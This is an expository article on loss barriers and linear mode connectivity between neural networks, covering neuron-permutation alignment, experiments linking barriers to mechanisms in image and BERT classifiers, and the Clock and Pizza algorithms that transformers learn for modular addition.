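# Loss barriers between networks whose algorithms are known: modular addition and group composition as test cases

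## Loss barriers, neuron order and networks with known algorithms

The loss barrier between two trained neural networks is the largest amount by which the loss along the straight line between their weights exceeds the value interpolated from their own losses. Weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and loss measures how badly a network's outputs fit the right answers. Two networks with no loss barrier between them show linear mode connectivity, meaning that blending their weights in any proportion gives a network about as good as the originals. Most pairs of independently trained networks have a barrier, often so high that the blended network does no better than guessing.

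Some researchers think a loss barrier between two networks means that they solve their task in different ways, while others attribute most barriers to the arbitrary order in which a network stores its neurons. Researchers can test these explanations on small networks trained on arithmetic, because they have worked out the algorithms inside them by other means.

### Measuring a barrier

Suppose networks A and B have the same architecture, so that each amounts to a list of weights in the same layout, θ_A and θ_B. The straight path between them consists of the blends

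θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ running from 0 to 1.

The blend is A at λ = 0, B at λ = 1, and the plain average of the two at λ = ½. To measure a barrier, a researcher loads a series of these blends into the network and computes the loss L of each, with no further training.

Two definitions of the barrier are in common use. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtract the mean of the two endpoints (they work with the error rate, but the formula carries over to loss):

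max L(θ(λ)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)].

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, subtract the level that a steady change from one endpoint loss to the other would have reached at the same λ:

max { L(θ(λ)) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)] }.

The definitions agree when A and B have equal losses but can disagree when the losses differ. In an invented example, A has a loss of 0.10, B has a loss of 0.30, and two possible paths connect them.

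| λ | Interpolated level | Loss on a smooth path | Loss on a path with a bump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

On the smooth path, the mean-based definition gives a barrier of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, even though the loss just rises steadily from the better network to the worse one. The interpolated definition gives zero, which is why Entezari and colleagues prefer it. On the path with a bump, the two definitions give 0.72 and 0.70, so the choice makes little difference for a barrier of that size.

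In practice, researchers don't expect a barrier of exactly zero. Frankle and colleagues evaluated 30 evenly spaced blends and counted a rise in error below 2% as no barrier. Entezari and colleagues found that evaluating the midpoint alone was enough, because it came within 0.0001 of the true maximum in their experiments. But a single number doesn't show the shape of the curve. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) found that for image classifiers with matched neuron order, test accuracy rises slightly near either end of the path, by about 0.18 percentage points in their widest main setting, before falling towards the middle.

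### Loss and accuracy, straight paths and curved ones

A barrier in loss is not always a barrier in accuracy, the share of inputs that a network gets right. A classifier gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and picks the answer with the highest score. Dividing all the scores by four doesn't change which answer it picks, but it raises the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is low only when the right answer scores much higher than the others.

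Averaging weights can cause this kind of shrinkage. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) describes the average of two very wide networks with a rule: its output at layer ℓ is (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two originals' outputs at that layer. If two three-layer networks each put the right answer 4 points ahead of a single rival, the rule gives their average a lead of (4 + 4)/8 = 1 point. The average still answers correctly, but its loss is 0.31, compared with 0.02 for the originals. In the paper's experiments, averaged networks that were wide enough nearly matched the originals in accuracy but had visibly higher loss. Rescaling the logits by one fitted constant closed most of that gap. A reported barrier is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to loss or accuracy.

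The straightness of the path matters as well. Mode connectivity, without the word "linear", requires only that some continuous path of low loss exist. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, use quadratic curves of the form

θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B,

where θ_M is a third set of weights, which they train so as to keep the loss low along the curve. With that much freedom the search usually succeeds, and earlier studies of image classifiers had already joined independently trained networks by curved paths of nearly constant loss. A straight path leaves nothing to tune, so its staying low is a much stronger fact about the two networks.

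According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), researchers commonly find straight paths with low loss in two settings: when the networks share an early stretch of training, and when their weights are aligned first. To demonstrate the effect of shared training, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of one randomly initialized image classifier on the same data in different random orders. For all but the smallest architecture, error on the path between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier disappeared for ResNet-20, a standard small image network, when the copies shared the first 3% of training.

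### Why the order of neurons matters

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons. Neuron 1 computes max(0, x), which the output layer multiplies by 3. Neuron 2 computes max(0, −x), which the output layer multiplies by 5. The output is the sum of these two products, so x = 2 gives 6 and x = −2 gives 10. Storing the two neurons, with their weights, in the opposite order doesn't change the function the network computes, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

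If we average the weights of the two versions, each hidden neuron has input weight (1 − 1)/2 = 0 and output weight (3 + 5)/2 = 4, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every x. There is a large loss barrier between the two networks, even though they have the same function, algorithm and neurons.

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer does not change the function a network computes, provided the weights are reordered to match. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, set out the argument for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂η(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and η applies the same nonlinear function to each neuron separately. If P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, then replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves f unchanged, because η(PW₁x) = Pη(W₁x) and PᵀP is the identity. Deeper networks allow such a reordering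 in every hidden layer. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, calculate that a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings. Training starts from random weights and nothing favors one ordering over another, so two runs will almost never produce the same one.

Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that differences in neuron order account for most barriers between networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps on random batches of examples. They proposed that, if the network is wide enough, most SGD solutions belong to a set of networks whose neurons can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. They set aside other function-preserving changes, such as rescaling a neuron's weights, reasoning that SGD tends to settle on one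 particular scaling.

Their support for it was indirect. They proved a version for untrained, randomly initialized networks with one hidden layer. They also trained more than 3,000 networks and found that barriers between independent networks vary with width, depth and dataset much as barriers between shuffled copies of a single network do. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the same pattern could appear if trained networks fell into several truly different families, with barriers both within and between families. Testing the conjecture directly would require a method for finding the right reordering.

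### Activation matching and weight matching

Ainsworth and colleagues provided fast methods for permutation alignment, which reorders the neurons of network B and leaves network A unchanged. The two most widely used methods differ in what they compare.

Activation matching pairs neurons that are active on the same examples. It runs the same training examples through both networks and records the output of every hidden neuron on each example. It then scores each pairing of a neuron in A with a neuron in the same layer of B by the dot product of their recorded outputs, which is high when both neurons are active on the same examples. A standard algorithm for the linear assignment problem finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. Each layer is a separate problem with an exact solution. The method then reorders B's neurons to follow the pairing, moving each neuron's incoming and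 outgoing weights together.

Weight matching needs no data. It searches for the order of B's neurons that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. With one hidden layer, the score for pairing a neuron in A with one in B is the sum of the products of their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights. In the two-neuron example, keeping the stored order scores 14 + 14 = 28 and swapping scores 10 + 26 = 36, so the method swaps the neurons. Averaging the aligned networks then gives the original network.

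With more hidden layers the problem is hard because the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbors, and no known algorithm solves it exactly in reasonable time. The method therefore uses a greedy search. It starts from the stored order, visits the hidden layers in random sequence, finds the best order for each while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. The search always ends, because every change raises the total score and the number of orderings is finite, but it may not find the best ordering. It took about three seconds on the network with three layers of 512 neurons.

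Ainsworth and colleagues gave the conjecture its first direct support on realistic networks. They removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and between ResNet-20 networks, many times wider than the standard version, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). A barrier remained between ResNet-20 networks of standard width. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, alignment cut the barrier by 67%.

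They also built by hand two tiny networks that classify points by whether x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. One tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. All four possible alignments of their neurons leave a barrier. This shows that a difference in the sequence of steps can by itself produce a barrier, but it does not refute the conjecture, which covers only solutions that SGD finds.

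There is now also evidence for other architectures, including transformers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports a low barrier for Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and a significantly higher one for the similarly sized OLMo-7B.

Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish a weak and a strong reading of the conjecture. Under the weak reading, each pair of networks has some reordering of neurons that connects them. The strong reading requires a single reordering of each network that connects it to all the others at once. They find good evidence for the weak reading in wide networks and very little for the strong one. The weak reading is enough for comparing two networks.

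Width may also explain some of the success credited to alignment. When Ito and colleagues averaged ResNet-20 networks 32 times the standard width without reordering their neurons, accuracy fell by only 2.7 percentage points. With weight matching it fell by 5.1 points, though results varied considerably between runs.

A failed alignment is even harder to interpret. If a barrier remains after alignment, there may be no good ordering, or the search may have missed it among the 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orderings. Sharma and colleagues therefore don't count a failed search as evidence either way.

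### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition is the task of computing a + b and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. When p = 12, for example, 9 + 5 = 2, as on a clock face. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in missing entries in the tables of this and similar operations. They presented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4, and the network has to learn any structure it uses from the entries it sees.

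The table has only p × p entries, so one can compute the loss of each blend over the entire task, with no sampling error, and see exactly which sums it gets wrong. An image classifier, by contrast, can be tested only on a sample of possible pictures. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They trained small transformers on 30% of these and tested them on the rest.

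Power and colleagues first reported grokking on these tasks. A network that groks generalizes to unseen examples long after it has fitted the training examples. In their best-known run, a small transformer learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It got nearly all of the training half right within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. Nanda and colleagues trained addition networks that generalized after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They saw no grokking without regularization, meaning some pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Regularization may not always be necessary, since the million-step run used no weight decay.

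Grokking can mislead comparisons of loss barriers, because two networks can both be perfect on the training pairs when one has memorized them and the other has learned a general rule. Accuracy on unseen pairs distinguishes the two, so a comparison of algorithms should use only networks that are also accurate on those pairs.

### Barriers as evidence of different mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues argue that two networks rely on different mechanisms if a loss barrier remains on the straight line between them after accounting for neuron order and similar symmetries. They define a mechanism as the set of changes to the input, such as replacing a photograph's background, that leave a network's performance intact.

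To test this inference, researchers need pairs of networks whose mechanisms they know independently of the barrier, because the barrier alone can't show whether the networks really differ or the alignment failed. Modular addition can supply such pairs because Nanda and colleagues worked out their networks' algorithm from the weights and activations, and confirmed it by deleting components and measuring the effect on performance, without averaging any networks.

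Lubana and colleagues define "mechanism" in terms of which input features a network depends on. Any network that adds correctly must depend on both a and b, so two such networks would count as mechanistically similar under that definition even if they computed the sum by quite different steps. Modular addition therefore tests a finer claim than the one they defended, namely that barriers also reflect differences between algorithms that use the same information and give the same answers.

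## Experiments with planted cues in images and text

The main experimental evidence linking barriers to mechanisms comes from two 2022 studies. Lubana and colleagues planted artificial cues in photographs and compared image classifiers that relied on the cues with classifiers that did not. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues compared text classifiers that handled misleading sentences differently.

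### Mechanisms defined by what a network ignores

To define a mechanism exactly, Lubana and colleagues suppose that independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background, generate each image. An intervention changes only one factor. A network is invariant to the intervention if giving that factor random values does not raise the network's average loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions. A network that recognizes cows by their shape is therefore dissimilar from one that relies on the grass behind them, even if both give every ordinary photograph the same label.

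They claim that if a barrier remains after alignment between two networks with low loss on the same dataset, the networks use different mechanisms. The paper's abstract presents this as demonstrated, but the body labels it a conjecture. Equivalently, the claim is that some alignment removes the barrier between any two such networks that are mechanistically similar.

In a simplified setting, the paper proves something closer to the converse. The proof concerns networks with one hidden layer whose output is the plain average of the neurons' outputs, where each neuron computes max(0, input). Suppose two such networks fit the data perfectly, and on some example a neuron receives 4 in one network and −2 in the other. Its outputs are 4 and 0, which average 2. In the averaged network, the neuron receives 1 and outputs 1, which is too little. No other neuron can make up the shortfall, because max(0,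 ·) of an average never exceeds the average of the separate outputs. The averaged network therefore gets the example wrong. For the path to have no barrier, matched neurons must be active on exactly the same examples.

The next step in the proof is that networks relying on features of different complexity have neurons that are active at different rates, so no reordering can match them. A feature's complexity is roughly the number of thresholds a network needs to read the label from it. The theorem therefore establishes a barrier between networks whose mechanisms differ in complexity. It does not cover different mechanisms of equal complexity, or show that a barrier implies different mechanisms. It also depends on every neuron adding to the output. In an ordinary network, some output weights are negative, so the errors could cancel.

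A small experiment in the same setting bears on the conjecture. Lubana and colleagues trained networks with 512 hidden neurons on 50,000 artificial examples containing two features. A single threshold on one feature separated the two classes, while the classes alternated in five bands along the other feature. Two networks that relied on the banded feature had no barrier between them once aligned, even though they had started from different random weights. A barrier remained between a network that used the banded feature and one that used the simple feature.

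The paper also states that if the networks are large enough, a continuous low-loss path, not necessarily straight, joins any two good solutions, whatever their mechanisms. The proof cites one theorem that needs only one spare neuron per layer but seems to assume that the smallest network able to fit the data has a single solution up to reordering, which would leave no different mechanisms to connect. Another theorem avoids that assumption but needs a layer with about two neurons per training example. The evidence for curved low-loss paths between practical networks is therefore mostly experimental.

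### Box cues in photographs

For the main experiments, Lubana and colleagues added a 3 × 3 pixel box to CIFAR-10 photographs, with its position indicating the class. They trained one ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on data with boxes and another on data without. The network trained with boxes came to rely on them, because networks tend to learn the easiest useful feature first. To confirm this, they tested both networks on images with the box present, absent or randomly moved, and on images that kept the box but replaced the photograph with a different one. Moving the box sharply reduced the accuracy of the network trained with boxes but didn't change the other network's accuracy.

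The straight path between the two networks had a barrier, and activation matching did not remove it. A quadratic curve connecting them was easy to find, but it kept performance high only on the kind of data used to find it. Accuracy on the altered images changed along the curve, so networks at different points on it relied on different features. The same pattern appeared with another architecture, VGG-13, and with two other datasets. The paper plots the barriers but does not list their heights.

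This comparison lacks an important control. Alignment can fail even between networks trained in the same way, as it did for Ainsworth and colleagues with the narrower ResNet-20 at standard width. To attribute the barrier to the box, we would want to see alignment succeed between two ResNet-18s trained without boxes from different random starts. The matched pairs in the one-hidden-layer experiment provide this control, but only for far simpler networks.

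The fine-tuning experiments partly avoid the problem, because both networks in a pair descend from the same weights. The researchers trained a network on data containing boxes, continued training it on images without boxes for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and compared the networks before and after. With a small or medium learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, there was no barrier, and the network still used boxes when they were present. With a large learning rate, there was a barrier, and the network no longer relied on boxes. This also happened at every learning rate when all the original training images had boxes. These results are better evidence that barriers are associated with changes in mechanism, but larger steps also move the weights further, and distance alone might produce both the barrier and the change.

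Lubana and colleagues then tried to change a network's mechanism by deliberately creating a barrier. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, trains on 2,500 images without cues and adds two terms to the loss. The barrier term raises the loss on the straight path back to the original network. The invariance term makes the network's internal responses to each class similar with and without the cue. The table gives accuracy in percent for networks whose original training data had cues in 60% of the images. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the box's color and position together encoded the class. When the photograph is replaced, accuracy is scored against the class indicated by the cue, so high accuracy in that case means that the network follows the cue.

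| Dataset and fine-tuning method | No cue | Cue present | Cue randomized | Photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary (medium learning rate) | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10, both added terms | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| CIFAR-10, invariance term only | 75.8 | 93 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary (medium learning rate) | 44.4 | 99.2 | 12.8 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100, both added terms | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
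| CIFAR-100, invariance term only | 44.7 | 99.8 | 17.5 | 81.6 |

On CIFAR-10 the invariance term alone produced much of the effect. On CIFAR-100 it had almost no effect without the barrier term, which is the paper's most direct evidence that pushing a network behind a loss barrier can change what it relies on. The barrier term does not account for neuron order, so training could in principle have satisfied it by rearranging neurons and keeping the old mechanism, but in these runs the network's behavior changed.

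### Clusters of text classifiers

Juneja and colleagues looked for differences in mechanism that arose by chance, whereas Lubana and colleagues built them into the training data. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT, a language model from 2018. They studied 100 models trained on MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), 100 on QQP (deciding whether two questions are duplicates) and 48 on CoLA (deciding whether a sentence is grammatical). All started from the same pretrained weights. Within a task, the models differed only in the order of the training data and, for MNLI and QQP, in the random starting weights of the final layer.

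The researchers measured the convexity gap between each pair of models, which is the largest barrier on any segment of the line between them. They calculated it from the loss on ordinary validation examples, measured at every tenth of the line, and grouped models with small gaps between them. They then compared the groups on diagnostic sets, which contain examples where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the MNLI diagnostic set, for instance, a model has to classify "The dog was scared by the cat" as not following from "The dog scared the cat", although the two sentences share their main words.

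| Task and measure | Ordinary test, larger cluster | Ordinary test, smaller cluster | Diagnostic set, larger cluster | Diagnostic set, smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, F1 score | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The clearest result is on MNLI, where the best of the twelve models in the smaller cluster scored only about 16% on the diagnostic set. Juneja and colleagues concluded that these models treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while the larger cluster is sensitive to sentence structure. Even so, the larger cluster scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which means it also followed the shortcut most of the time.

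The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. On QQP, the clusters differ by seven standard deviations of the larger cluster in ordinary performance, but by only 2.4 on the diagnostic set. The researchers accept that the diagnostic set may not capture how the clusters actually differ. On CoLA, the smaller cluster contains only one model.

Neuron order probably does not explain the clusters. When Juneja and colleagues applied the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues, the best alignment they found left every neuron in place, as expected for models with the same pretrained weights. The distance between models' weights is harder to rule out as an explanation. Clusters based on that distance predicted diagnostic scores very well, while clusters based on ordinary barrier height predicted them less well than those based on the convexity gap. Juneja and colleagues say that distance may matter more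 than the barrier. But they also found that distance rose faster with the convexity gap within clusters than between them, which suggests that the two measures are not interchangeable.

### From a barrier to a mechanism, and from no barrier to no difference

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a barrier between two networks implies that they use different mechanisms. Their fine-tuning results and the MNLI clusters support this. But Juneja and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture and longer pretraining, and found barriers of similar size without clear clusters. RoBERTa also did much better than BERT on the MNLI diagnostic set. RoBERTa's barriers might reflect a difference in mechanism that the set does not test, or no difference in mechanism at all. Either way, a barrier of a given size did not mean the same thing in two closely related models.

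The opposite inference, from the absence of a barrier to a shared mechanism, is weaker. Lubana and colleagues prove a limited version of it, showing that no barrier-free path connects mechanisms of different complexity in the simplified network. They say that dissimilar models might still be linearly connected, and note that any weighted average of two solutions to a system of linear equations is also a solution. For example, suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ always equal the right answer in the training data, and one model outputs x₁ while the other outputs x₂. Every weighted average of the two models is also correct on this data, so there is no barrier even though the models rely on different inputs.

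In the text experiments, diagnostic accuracy within the larger MNLI cluster had a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so models with little or no barrier between them could behave quite differently. On the straight path between two models that relied on the word-overlap shortcut, loss on the diagnostic set fell markedly towards the middle. Behavior on unusual data can therefore change along a path even when loss on ordinary data stays low.

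Readers have sometimes confused the two inferences. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites Lubana and colleagues as showing that linearly connected vision models use similar mechanisms, which is the converse of their conjecture. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) states the conjecture in its original direction but presents it as a finding. It also derives new theoretical cases in which linear connectivity fails.

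Later work has mostly extended the idea to new settings, and direct replications of either study are hard to find. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* (2026) compares adapters (small sets of weights added to a pretrained model) trained for a task in English and in other languages. On sentence inference and question answering, there was no error barrier between the English adapter and the others, and the English adapter already worked in the other languages. On mathematics, this barrier-free connection did not hold. These results agree with the earlier finding that connectivity tracks generalization, but they do not identify the mechanisms involved.

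### Behavior as a stand-in for mechanism

Both 2022 studies infer a network's mechanism from how it behaves on altered inputs. Two networks that respond differently when a box moves must compute something differently, but two that respond alike may still reach their answers by different steps, or differ in their use of a feature that the studies did not alter.

Neither study traced the weights that detect a box or compare word order. "Sensitive to sentence structure" describes a pattern of scores on diagnostic sentences, and different circuits in BERT could produce that pattern.

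## The Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition

Researchers have traced through the weights how trained networks compute modular addition. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) described a circuit that adds numbers by rotating points around a circle. Nanda had not predicted this method and discovered it by reverse-engineering a trained network. Nanda and colleagues then supplied detailed evidence for it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the circuit's algorithm the Clock and proposed that some similar networks use a different one, the Pizza.

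### Addition as rotation

The Clock places the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The number a becomes the point

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa),

and b becomes E_b in the same way. The point for a lies at the angle wa, so adding two numbers amounts to adding two angles. The network can get the point at the summed angle by multiplying coordinates, using the addition formulas of trigonometry:

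cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

It then gives each possible answer c a logit, which is the dot product of this new point with the point for c:

cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos w(a + b − c).

When c is the right answer, w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns, so the cosine reaches its maximum of 1. If p is prime, the cosine is less than 1 for every other answer.

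With p = 12 and k = 1, neighboring numbers are 30° apart. To add 9 and 5, the Clock starts from the points at 270° and 150°, which are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas give the point (0.5, 0.87), which lies at 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 gets a logit of 1, and its neighbors 1 and 3 each get 0.87.

When p is larger, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same logit as the right one. With p = 113 and k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, while the right answer gets 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990. If the network adds the logits from both frequencies, the right answer gets 2 and the wrong one gets about 0.01. Other wrong answers still score well at both frequencies, so the network needs a few more frequencies.

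### Evidence for the circuit

The main network Nanda and colleagues studied is a one-layer transformer. An embedding table turns each number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads combine the lists for a and b, and the result goes to 512 hidden neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, max(0, input), and an output layer turns the neurons' activity into 113 logits.

Nanda and colleagues split the embedding table into waves with a Fourier transform. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had a noticeable size, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights leading from the hidden neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of a cosine and a sine wave at each of these five frequencies. Those ten waves define ten directions in the hidden layer, and the activity along each direction closely matched one of the addition formulas. For the cosine at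 frequency 14, the two largest terms were

44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb,

where an exact Clock would have equal coefficients. A pure wave in a + b explained 93.2% of the variance along this direction and more along the other nine.

A good fit could still describe something the network doesn't depend on, so the researchers also deleted or replaced parts of the computation, a method called ablation.

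| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas in sines and cosines | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the parts of the logits at the five frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the ten directions raises the network's loss above 4.73, the loss it would have if it gave every answer the same probability, whereas removing everything else lowers the loss. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the five frequencies to compute its answers.

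Four more networks, trained from different random starts, gave similar results. Each used three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run. In a comment on the 2022 post, Nanda argued that solutions at different frequencies are far apart in weight space and that no reordering of neurons could bring them close. If so, two Clock networks could have a loss barrier between them even though they use the same algorithm.

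### Where the multiplication happens

An attention head outputs a weighted average of what it takes from a and from b. In this network the weight on a was close to ½ + γ(cos wa − cos wb), leaving out a shift in phase, where γ is a constant. The weight on b was whatever remained to make a total of 1. Suppose that the head takes sin wa from a and sin wb from b. Its output is then ½(sin wa + sin wb) plus

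γ(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb) = γ[½ sin 2wa + ½ sin 2wb − sin w(a + b)].

The last term is the sine of the summed angle, one of the two quantities the Clock needs. The head can multiply because its attention weights also depend on the inputs.

Only two of the four heads multiply in this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The attention weights of the other two cancel, so together they pass on the plain sum of the two embeddings at all five frequencies. The hidden neurons must therefore produce the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues described the hidden layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other.

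The result also only approximates multiplication of points on a circle. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) examines the same five frequencies by letting the inputs vary continuously between whole numbers, and reports distortions and local reversals of orientation that exact multiplication would not produce.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, both trained on 80% of the sums modulo 59. Model A has constant attention, which gives both numbers the same fixed weight and so cannot multiply them. Model B has standard attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Zhong and colleagues concluded that Model A uses the Pizza algorithm and Model B uses the Clock, so the models differ in both their attention setting and their proposed algorithm.

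*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the Clock to modular multiplication, also treats the Clock and Pizza as separate algorithms. But Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that networks with either kind of attention learn the same algorithm.

The Pizza starts from the same points E_a and E_b but averages them. Their midpoint is

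½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs (a, b) with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the center of the circle. The difference a − b determines how far the midpoint is from the center, and on which side. If we cut the circle into slices around these lines, each answer corresponds to two opposite slices, and the network has to find which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

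The line lies at half the angle that the Clock would compute, so the network has to double it. Call the midpoint (x, y) and let t = w(a + b)/2. Zhong and colleagues observe that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The two agree exactly at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than 0.17. Subtracting the absolute values of the coordinates therefore gives

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b).

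The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives the sine:

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| sin w(a + b).

Taking the dot product with the point for c, as in the Clock, gives the Pizza logit:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b − c).

The Pizza logit is the Clock logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The absolute values also remove the distinction between the two sides of the center. A pair of ReLU neurons can compute each absolute value, because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so the Pizza algorithm doesn't need to multiply one input by the other.

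For 9 + 5 with p = 12, the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies at 210°, halfway between the center and the rim. The two absolute-value formulas give 0.18 and 0.35. The correct answer, 2, gets a logit of 0.40, compared with 0.35 for 3 and 0.34 for 1. The Pizza algorithm gets the sum right, but by a smaller margin than the Clock.

### How trained networks double the angle

Zhong and colleagues checked the angle doubling in the weights of a related network, which adds the two embeddings and passes them through two hidden layers with no attention. For one of its circles, they found 44 neurons in the first hidden layer, each responding to its own mixture of x and y. As the midpoint's angle t varied, the combined output of these neurons closely followed a wave in 2t. The ReLU in the second hidden layer was unnecessary, since removing it left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss.

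Yip and colleagues explain why so many neurons produce this wave. In networks with constant attention, each neuron has its own phase φ, and the weights from that neuron to the logits follow a wave with phase 2φ. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons' contributions approximates an integral over one full turn:

∫ max(0, cos(t + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c).

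Each neuron acts like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. The size of the midpoint only scales the result, which again gives the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. In the paper's main network, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency.

They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of these, every neuron with a clear wave had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. The errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks. The integral therefore describes many networks with constant attention well, though not all.

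### Opposite points and how networks compensate

Unlike the Clock, the Pizza algorithm has a weakness when a and b are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the center, which belongs equally to every slice. The table applies the exact formulas to several sums that equal 2 modulo p, with p = 12 and k = 1.

| Sum | Midpoint | Clock logit for 2 | Pizza logit for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
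| 1 + 1 | on the rim at 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 11 + 3 | halfway out at 30° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | at the center | 1 | 0 |
| 9 + 5 | halfway out at 210° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 8 + 6 | near the rim at 210° | 1 | 0.87 |

For 10 + 4, the Pizza algorithm gives every answer a logit of 0. The sum 11 + 5 = 4 has the same midpoint, so no later step could distinguish the two sums using this circle alone.

When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some pairs nearly are. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 10, the Pizza factor is only 0.03 at frequency 3, but 0.93 at frequency 17 and 0.13 at frequency 44. The circle at frequency 17 can therefore provide most of the answer.

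Model A also contains what Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas, which are further circles at twice the main frequencies. Doubling the frequency makes opposite points coincide, so their midpoint moves from the center to the rim. An accompanying pizza contributes

−cos w(a − b) cos w(a + b − c)

to the logit. For an opposite pair, w(a − b) is half a turn and −cos w(a − b) equals 1, so the contribution is largest exactly where the main circle gives nothing.

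These extra circles hardly matter in the finished Model A, which still gets 99.7% of sums right without them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the circles form early in training and that weight decay later shrinks them.

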